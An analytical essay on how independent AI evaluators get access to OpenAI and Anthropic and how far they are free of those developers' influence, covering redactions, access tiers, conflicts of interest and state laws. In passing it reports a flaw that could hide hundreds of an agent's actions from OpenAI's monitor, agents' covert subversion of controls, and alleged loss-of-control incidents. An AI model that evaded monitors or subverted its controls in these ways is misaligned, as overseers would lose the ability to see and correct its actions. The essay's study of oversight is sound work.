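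In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they said they expected more transparency in future.

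There is good reason to keep much of a report like that secret, because detailed instructions would help people evade the monitor. OpenAI said that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this, so readers have only OpenAI's word for the most reassuring claim.

Less was cut from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts in an online comment. They were details of an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. His claim is credible, and his description of the missing material helps readers judge it. Still, another researcher checking METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning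 would need the longer extracts.

A reviewer who has seen a report with and without redactions can help readers who have seen only the redacted version. For its review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence and commented on what Anthropic had removed. Such a review works only if the developer gives the reviewer everything relevant. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

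METR uses secrecy levels to limit what its own staff can see, which should reassure developers who fear leaks. It also means that fewer colleagues can challenge a mistaken finding before METR publishes it.

### The negotiations of October 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in September, they also promised not to control the results. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI wrote that assessors should have "editorial independence". The terms discussed in later negotiations were less generous, according to two unnamed people who described the talks to Reuters.

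The two people said that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would expose trade secrets or carry them to rivals. One of the two people said the proposals included having a developer's employees watch evaluators work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

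Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

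These replies don't directly contradict the two sources. Anthropic objected that the description did not fit all its discussions, so it may have fitted some. A company can also demand control and drop the demand within days. OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with its own record. Its 2025 contract extracts require written approval before publication, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the monitoring exercise that ended on 11 August. OpenAI may have changed its terms since then, but under any new contract somebody would still have to decide which redactions are "major".

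Anthropic's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar evaluators has a practical basis, because a new firm may not know which technical details are sensitive or how to avoid misreading internal data. But the distinction also means that evaluators have to earn the right to publish freely, and that Anthropic decides when they have earned it.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de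 empleado* (2026).

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

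The last exclusion could matter for safety. For example, a change in architecture might make a model's reasoning harder to read, and METR would have to detect the effect without studying the cause. METR could at least tell readers that the exclusion had limited its work.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This gives SecureBio a non-financial reason to please Anthropic, since its current review could affect whether it gets those terms.

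### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of the four agreements differ a lot. Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's post and Apollo's announcement.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They will test four claims:

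- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its controls.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claims seem to come from a proposal Apollo published on 1 October, so Apollo probably had real influence over the questions. It plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

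OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. A developer's motive will be hard to prove, because the passage that best supports an unfavourable finding will often contain technical details too, and OpenAI could have both an honest and a selfish reason to remove it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is therefore more useful than the rule against redacting findings simply because they are unfavourable.

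METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see samples of the model's versions, its actions and the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

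Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire will use its tools to examine what happens inside models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is assessing a company that might make its owners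 another offer.

METR refuses money from developers. The best public evidence of whether OpenAI would pay the other evaluators is its general policy of offering compensation. OpenAI's post also promised Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power they need.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed topic for each assessor |
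| Duration | "Ongoing", under Anthropic's September pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Talking to employees | Much as a colleague would, except on excluded subjects | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo and Transluce may speak to |
| Information off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | For Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
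| Power to block findings | None | None over Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may publicly judge | For Apollo, confidential information including evidence, with a right to explain the effect |

It is too early to judge either arrangement. On 23 November, METR's list of posts included two reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing from the new agreement with OpenAI. Apollo had listed no report from its pilot on 24 November. The lack of reports is no sign of obstruction, since the start date was still unknown in mid-November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

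### Is this employee-like access?

Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's. Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating this when Altman had already promised much more, and said nobody had a good answer. According to Mowshowitz, all three dismissed researchers saw the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

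Other critics pointed to particular restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine disclosed that it has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

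OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It connects the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that leading AI companies signed in September. The accord's terms do not include employee-like access.

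The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, for a few weeks and without Slack, would not have ordinary access. The assessments still have value. Access to source code, training data and unfinished models is far more than the GPT-4 testers had in 2023, and the questions Apollo and METR study are about as important as any in the field. Apollo wrote on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's (Apollo Research lists the post). It accepted less seven weeks later, probably because it would otherwise have had no access.

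### Can employees speak freely?

Von Arx said that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed. An evaluator with a million documents may not know which one matters until an employee mentions a meeting or a warning that managers ignored.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

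Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitor for a week in August because it slowed down training. Apollo finds no records of this, so it asks OpenAI for an attestation, and OpenAI declines. Readers may then learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something about its monitoring, but not that an engineer said a monitor was off for a week. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories, which is reasonable, but it also lets OpenAI learn what somebody told the evaluators. If only eight people are on the approved list and two of them worked on that monitor, managers may be able to guess who spoke.

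This is why the disputed dismissals at OpenAI matter to evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI attributes the dismissals to breaches of its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak attribute them to their contact with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz says all three dismissed researchers had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Companies need to protect secrets, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. But whichever account is true, being unsure where the limit is can be enough to stop an employee from answering an evaluator's question. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is common, evaluators will hear less even from people who are allowed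 to talk.

A precise rule would help more than a general promise of openness. Anthropic told employees that they may treat METR's team like colleagues, apart from three named exclusions, and that rule is fairly easy to follow. The day before Anthropic announced this, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would go further because managers would not know who said what.

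### Editorial freedom and the next contract

An evaluator whose contract lets it write whatever it likes may still have reasons for caution. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

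The admission is valuable because readers usually can't detect self-censorship. It also describes an unselfish motive. METR and Redwood may have believed that the public would learn more from ten polite investigations than from one blunt one that ended the practice. They may have been right. But each time an evaluator softens a report to protect future investigations, readers lose information now and may never get the benefit.

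OpenAI did not edit the report, but it kept considerable control over that investigation. It first allowed the researchers two days on site, and eventually six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Commenters on the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that it covered only activity from 7 to 13 July and only seven agreed questions. Those questions did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, but it concerns the kind of pattern that the investigators could not examine.

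The same commenters noted that the investigation had used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, and one argued that METR and Redwood's future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluator Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Income adds to this pressure when the developer also decides whether to renew the evaluator's contract. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million for a six-month assessment with full editorial freedom, and talks about a second contract begin in the fifth month, while the evaluator is writing its report. The evaluator then faces the same unspoken pressure as Accenture would when renewing its commercial deal with Anthropic. A three-year contract with no right to cancel would delay this problem until the third year, when the evaluator would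 again be writing reports while hoping for a renewal.

Several current arrangements have a next step of this kind. Transluce hopes to begin its longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, SecureBio may move up a tier, and METR still has to agree with OpenAI on the scope of its monitoring assessment. None of these steps depends on a fee, so refusing payment would not remove the pressure.

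Some evidence points the other way. METR and Redwood publicly reported new faults in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI still signed its agreement with METR 25 days later. This was a fairly weak test, because OpenAI had seen the findings in advance and could redact the summary. Apollo Research has also been willing to disappoint a developer. Its *Scheming research* states that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers can tell from such a refusal that the evaluator's involvement does not mean approval.

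An evaluator's decision not to start a study is the hardest to detect. An evaluator with enough staff for three studies a year might choose two routine capability tests and an analysis of public models, and leave out a study of how the developer it mainly works with handles employees' safety complaints. The developer then never has to redact a draft or refuse a request for access. Editorial freedom doesn't help, because it covers only what the evaluator writes.

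Mowshowitz observed that none of OpenAI's four November assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check was a central part of Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Readers can't tell from the published terms whether OpenAI refused to allow one, the assessors preferred other questions, or the assessors decided not to ask for one.

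## Which rules should an evaluator adopt before its income changes?

An evaluator should write its rules before anyone offers it money. While it has no paying clients, it can promise at no cost that no client will ever supply more than 30% of its income. After a developer offers it $90,000, the same promise could cost it most of that money, and whoever decides whether to make the promise has a conflict of interest. An evaluator can adopt all eight rules below by itself, though each has a loophole.

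| Rule | Conflict it addresses | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| No client supplies more than a set share of income | Fear of losing one large payer | Contracts with several subsidiaries, or payment in credits |
| No payment depends on results | A reward for a mild report | A final instalment due only when the client "accepts" the report |
| People who own shares in a developer take no part in evaluating it | Personal gain from a finding | Shares in a relative's name, or informal advice to the colleague who takes over |
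| A waiting period before joining a developer | Hope of a job there | Job talks during the evaluation, with a later starting date |
| No advisory work for developers under evaluation | Judging one's own advice | Free advice that leads to a paid evaluation |
| A public register of funders and interests | Conflicts that readers can't see | Gifts through intermediaries |
| Publication rights fixed before testing | Pressure while drafting | A very broad definition of confidential information |
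| A dated log of policy changes | Quietly relaxing a rule for an attractive deal | Changing the rule after talks begin but before signature |

### What AEF-1 requires

NPR found that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules. The closest they have is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and a checklist. METR, whose staff contributed to it, says it covers independence, access and transparency.

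The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes AEF-1's main conditions on independence in a critical post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions follow, including one about shares and one about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Dave and colleagues mention that AEF-1 also covers recusal and pay that depends on findings.

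The condition on control sets no numerical threshold, so a developer could supply 60% of an evaluator's income and still truthfully say that it had never given the evaluator an order. The evaluator might sincerely agree that nobody controlled it.

Transluce, METR and SecureBio are the three evaluators known to use AEF-1, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists them as early adopters. Transluce used it in an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, and METR used it in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1. Others may use the checklist without telling the Forum.

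These evaluators answer the checklist's questions about themselves, and two of them helped create it. One of the two, Transluce, founded and chairs the Forum. A checker from outside the Forum would be more convincing than another member, because people move between member organizations. For example, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that a METR board member used to be a founding adviser to Transluce.

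Brundage and colleagues go further for auditors who would have deep access to a developer's secrets. They would require disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and propose standard terms of engagement so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An evaluator can adopt disclosure and cooling-off periods on its own, but standard terms work only if most evaluators use them.

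### How large a share may one client supply?

The international code of ethics for accountants imposes different duties at its 30% and 15% thresholds. The 15% threshold applies to "public interest entities", such as listed companies, banks and insurers.

| Audit client | Share of the firm's total fees | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Over 30% for five years in a row | Decide whether a review of the fifth year's audit by an outside accountant would be an adequate safeguard and, if so, arrange one |
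| Public interest | Over 15% for two years in a row | Consider an outside review before it issues the second year's opinion, and make sure the public learns of its dependence |
| Public interest | Over 15% for five years in a row | Resign after the fifth year's opinion, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying is in the public interest |

A firm may exceed either threshold. A single contract that brought in 60% of its fees would trigger neither in the first year, although the firm would still have to assess the threat to its independence. The code is much stricter about contingent fees, and forbids them in any amount for audits.

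An evaluator should react faster than this. It may publish only three or four reports about a developer in five years, so a review in the fifth year would come too late for most of them. It could use the code's thresholds without its delays by naming any client that supplies more than 15% of its income and refusing any contract that would take a client above 30%.

The contract itself adds to total income, so the largest permitted contract is more than 30% of what the evaluator already earns:

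largest contract = other income × limit ÷ (1 − limit)

An evaluator with $60,000 of other income could accept about $25,700 under a 30% limit, or $10,600 under a 15% one.

The rule also needs to define "one client". Subsidiaries should count together with their parent company, and free credits should count at their market price. Industry bodies are harder to classify. SecureBio reported that in 2025 it had several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", apparently meaning the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded. If one developer supplies a quarter of such a body's budget, an evaluator could count a quarter of the body's grant as that developer's money.

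The period over which income is counted matters too. For a project with $60,000 a year in grants, a $90,000 contract is 60% of one year's income but only 33% of three years' income. An evaluator that wants the contract will be tempted to use the three-year figure, so it is safer to apply the limit to any twelve-month period.

### Job offers, former employers and shares

AEF-1's employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation. When METR reviewed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR had apparently disclosed these talks, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own report. He gives two other examples. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention it. A co-author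 of Transluce's mental health report, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion.

None of these cases shows that anyone changed a finding. AEF-1's general disclosure condition could be read to cover all three, since a job offer is plainly relevant to an evaluation. But an evaluator in a hurry will answer only the specific questions, and a truthful "No" can mislead readers.

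Medical and scientific journals solved part of this problem long ago by asking authors about past interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields and that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI. The criticism is fair on this point, and the gap would be easy to fill.

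An evaluator could require its staff to disclose any work for a developer in the past four years, and bar them from evaluating a former employer for one year after they leave it. A four-year ban would exclude too many of the people who know how developers train and monitor their models.

Waiting periods for employees who leave to join a developer are harder to enforce, partly because California, where many developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for another company. But an evaluator can control who works on an evaluation. It could require staff to report any job approach from a developer within a few days, and to leave that developer's evaluation as soon as they decide to talk. Someone who runs a project alone has nobody to replace her, so she could instead promise publicly not to work for any developer she ranks until a year after her last ranking. If she broke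 the promise, she would lose only her reputation, but readers would at least know to look again at her old reports.

Rules on shares should cover competitors of the company being evaluated. Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1 as allowing Anthropic to control an evaluator that tests OpenAI, as long as the evaluator discloses Anthropic's shareholding. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one the guideline covers. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendation. Similarly, someone who owns shares in Anthropic could explain a test method to colleagues evaluating OpenAI, but should not score the answers or approve the conclusions. The rule should exempt broad index funds, because most of them hold Google, Microsoft and Meta, and almost nobody with a pension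 could otherwise evaluate those companies.

### Payment terms and advice

The ban on pay that depends on results is the least controversial of the eight rules. AEF-1, the open letter and Apollo's policy all address such pay. A contract can still make pay depend on results by accident. If the last $30,000 of a $90,000 fee is due when the client accepts the final report, a client that dislikes the report can keep asking for revisions and withhold that money until the evaluator gives in. Payment should fall due on fixed dates, and the client should owe the full amount if it ends the work early.

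A developer could also reward a mild report afterwards. Apollo Research refuses investments and "miscellaneous grants" from organisations it evaluates, which removes one way of doing so. A more common reward is renewing the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation because evaluators who work repeatedly with the same developer may grow too familiar with it. If the contract also rules out renewal for two years, the evaluator has less reason to soften its last report. But the developer then has to explain its systems to a new evaluator, and in a field this small it may soon run out of qualified replacements.

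An evaluator that is paid to help a developer design a monitoring system will later be judging its own design. The open letter bans only "significant" business with the developer and doesn't define the word. A small evaluator can avoid arguments over what counts as significant by doing no such business.

An evaluator that bans paid advice to the developers it evaluates still has to decide what counts as advice. Telling a developer which harmful actions its monitor missed, and how, is part of the evaluation, and so is retesting the monitor after a repair. Designing the repair is advice. The ban should cover unpaid advice too, because an evaluator that designs a repair for free and is then hired to test it has the same reason to find that it works.

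### What to publish before anyone asks

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator, paid or unpaid, can change the starting point for these negotiations by putting its standard contract on its website. A developer that wants other terms then has to ask for an exception, which the evaluator can publish.

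An evaluator can base its redaction clause on the open letter, which would give a developer only a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The evaluator could add that the report appears as written if the developer doesn't reply within 14 days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also covers access rights and control of the evaluator's notes, which a publication clause can easily miss. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict access halfway through an assessment, or to prevent evaluators from following up a worrying result. The contract should also settle who keeps the notes, because a developer that controls them can influence the report before anyone drafts it.

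A register of funders should give each funder's name and the amount, purpose and dates of the funding. It should also list the relevant investments of anyone who can change a finding. Small donors can stay anonymous without much harm. Bak-Coleman lists donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies among the gaps in AEF-1. An evaluator could ask anyone who gives more than 10% of its income whether they own a large stake in a developer, and publish the answer or the refusal to answer.

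A log of policy changes lets readers match each report to the rules in force when it appeared. An evaluator can safely apply a stricter rule at once, such as METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees, which replaced a looser rule. Before relaxing a rule, it could wait six months, and it could choose not to apply the change to any developer it is already negotiating with. Otherwise it could raise its limit from 30% to 60% one day and sign a contract that exceeds the old limit the next, even with both dates recorded in the log.

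### A first contract worth $90,000

In a hypothetical project, one person ranks the safety practices of eight developers. Her only income is $60,000 a year in grants. The developer she ranks sixth offers her $90,000 for a year of private testing.

If an evaluator with $60,000 a year in grants accepted a $90,000 contract, her income would rise to $150,000, and 60% of it would come from the client. Under a 30% limit on the client's share, she could accept a contract of at most about $25,700. To accept the full $90,000, she would need $210,000 a year from other sources, three and a half times what she has. She would also have a financial reason to avoid giving the client a poor grade. If a poor grade created a 25% chance of losing a second $90,000 contract, her expected loss would be $22,500, more than a third of her grants.

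| Choice | Her yearly income | Who is in the ranking | Main conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $60,000 | All eight developers | She may hope for another offer |
| Accept and disclose | $150,000 | All eight | She grades a client that supplies 60% of her income |
| Accept and stop ranking the client | $150,000 | Seven | She grades her client's competitors |
| Put the paid work in a separate company that she owns | $150,000 from both | All eight | She still grades a client that supplies 60% of her income |

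Refusing the offer leaves the least conflict of interest, but some remains. If she raises the developer's grade a month later for good reasons, readers who hear about the offer may suspect that she is trying to revive it. A dated note of the offer and her refusal would help. She might also make a counter-offer of $25,700, which would respect the limit, but she would still be grading a company that pays her. A percentage limit suits an evaluator who has several clients and doesn't rank them, while an evaluator who ranks companies should take no money from them.

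Disclosure warns readers about the conflict but doesn't tell them how far to adjust the grade. It may even make the bias worse. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from ranking AI systems on safety, but an evaluator could easily feel that disclosure is enough.

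If she stops ranking the client, she no longer has to grade the company that pays her. But she still grades seven of its rivals, and a lower grade for any of them could help the client. The client also escapes a ranking in which it placed sixth out of eight, and $90,000 is a low price for a large developer to pay for that. She should keep the client's last grade on the page, with its date and the reason she stopped. It would be better still if an outsider the client doesn't pay graded it from then on.

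If the woman who grades the client set up a separate company for the client's work and kept the profit, she would still receive $90,000 of her $150,000 from the client. The ranking project would comply with the 30% limit only on paper, because its accounts would show only grants and the client's share of its income would be 0%. A separate company can limit her legal liability and keep grant money from subsidising a client's work, which are good reasons to set one up. But it removes the conflict only if somebody else owns it and keeps the profit, and then she loses the income that made the offer attractive.

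Separation inside one organisation helps more when different people do the two kinds of work. SecureBio's detection division, which looks for signs of new outbreaks, has received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, while its AI division tests models from many developers, including OpenAI. The testers don't depend on that grant, but SecureBio's leaders have good reason to care about the budgets of both divisions.

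An evaluator who can't afford to refuse a contract should accept it and have an outsider grade the client, because a promise to be careful would not be enough.

### Steps before, at and after signature

The order of the steps matters because some are useless if the evaluator takes them late. For example, if she publishes a copy of the ranking after agreeing on a price, it can't show what she thought of the client before the offer.

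Before she signs, she should:

1. Publish a dated copy of the current ranking and its scoring rules, and record the offer in her log.
2. Hand over the client's grade to someone she named in advance.
3. Calculate the client's share of her income over twelve months, including credits and payments from its subsidiaries.
4. Tell her existing funders who the client is, and check that their grants allow paid work.
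5. Send the client her standard contract and keep a list of the changes it requests.

On the day she signs, she should:

6. Make sure that the final contract has fixed payment dates, a deadline for reviewing reports, a right to disclose redactions and an end date.
7. Publish the client's name, the amount, the subject of the work and every departure from the standard contract.
8. Put a notice beside the client's last grade.

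Afterwards, she should:

9. Record any request from the client that concerns the ranking.
10. Disclose the contract in every report about the client's competitors, as well as in reports about the client.
11. Recalculate the client's share every three months, and accept no more of its money while it is above the limit.
12. Wait a year after the last payment before grading the client again.
13. Ask an outsider to compare the grades from before and after the contract.

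The comparison in the last step could reveal a sudden rise in the client's grade, but eight developers are too few to reveal a small bias. If the client won't let her name it, she should stop at the fifth step and decline. Epoch's trouble over FrontierMath began with a similar restriction.

### Would strict limits put small evaluators out of business?

METR receives large donations, so it can afford strict rules. A project with $60,000 a year may have to close under them and stop publishing. Most of the rules require only time, though. A register, a log, a standard contract and a ban on result-based pay might take a week to write and a few hours a month to maintain. Only the limit on one client's share of income and the ban on advice are likely to reduce a small evaluator's income much.

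Strict rules also put an evaluator at a competitive disadvantage. If it refuses a $90,000 contract, the developer can offer the contract to another evaluator with no limit, and the less careful of the two may end up doing the testing. No single evaluator can prevent this. The AI Evaluator Forum could make it less likely by adding a common limit to AEF-1, which would have much the same effect as the standard terms that Brundage and colleagues propose. Developers could still hire an evaluator outside the Forum, but they would have to explain why.

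A temporary exception is reasonable for an evaluator that sells tests and publishes no ranking. Accountants allow for this too. Under their code, they should consider whether a firm expects to diversify when they assess how serious its dependence on a client is. An evaluator could let its first client exceed 30% for a year if an outsider reviews every report about that client before publication. It should publish the date by which the share must fall to 30%. Suppose it has $60,000 in grants and finds two more clients at $40,000 each. Its other income is then $140,000, so it could renew the first client's contract for up to $60,000, or 30% of the new $200,000 total.

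The form of the income also affects how many clients one person can serve. SecureBio has licensed its evaluations to several developers, which it described as a move toward a more durable model. Each new licence takes less work than a new assessment because several developers can use the same tests. An evaluator whose rent is covered for three years by a grant has less to fear from an angry client. Payment in advance also helps, because an evaluator that receives the full $90,000 before testing begins can lose only the renewal over a harsh report.

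The open letter calls for funding that continues even after evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. An evaluator can't guarantee this itself, because the money has to come from someone else. Until such funding exists, a few small evaluators will probably be able to pay their bills only with one developer's money. They can still do useful testing, but they should describe themselves as that developer's contractors and stop ranking its competitors.

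## What can law and pooled funding do that an evaluator cannot?

An evaluator with strict rules can turn down a contract, but it can't stop the developer from offering the work to someone less strict. Legislators can require developers to undergo evaluation, decide who is qualified to do it, choose an evaluator for each developer, and collect and pay out the money. A law can use one of these powers and leave the rest with the developer.

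Suppose a state required yearly evaluations but let developers choose and pay their evaluators. Even reluctant developers would have to hire an evaluator, so lenient evaluators might get more business. If the state licensed evaluators but did not require evaluations, a developer that disliked all the licensed evaluators could hire none.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? |
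|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | A state agency, under criteria due by 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | Auditors must register from 2029 and follow rules in the act |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large ones, every year from 2028 | The act sets requirements but names no licensing body |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted May 2026 | No | A state department can approve up to five |
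| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Very large ones, every six months | The Department of Commerce |

In California and Illinois, the developer still chooses and pays its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues list eight American measures that legislators had enacted or proposed by October 2026, and don't mention a pooled fund in any of them.

### California's two laws

SB 813 creates an official status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to publish its criteria. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO.

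The act lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO manages its conflicts of interest, whether the company controls it, and whether it depends on the company for its operations or management. The act doesn't cap the share of income that can come from one client, so an evaluator that earned 80% of its money from one developer could argue that it met every condition. The agency could still refuse the designation if it thought the money affected the evaluator's judgement.

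SB 813 requires each IVO to report annually to the agency and the legislature any change in its governance policies or funding sources that bears on its independence. An IVO that sold shares to investors in February might not have to report the sale until the following January, and by then it could have evaluated several models. An IVO can redact trade secrets from the report, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the secrets.

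Under an early draft of SB 813, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That draft also had the state's attorney general choose the certifying bodies, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the presumption, and under the final act an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Developers therefore have less reason to hire an IVO, but they also have less to gain from finding a lenient one.

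AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are more specific than those in SB 813:

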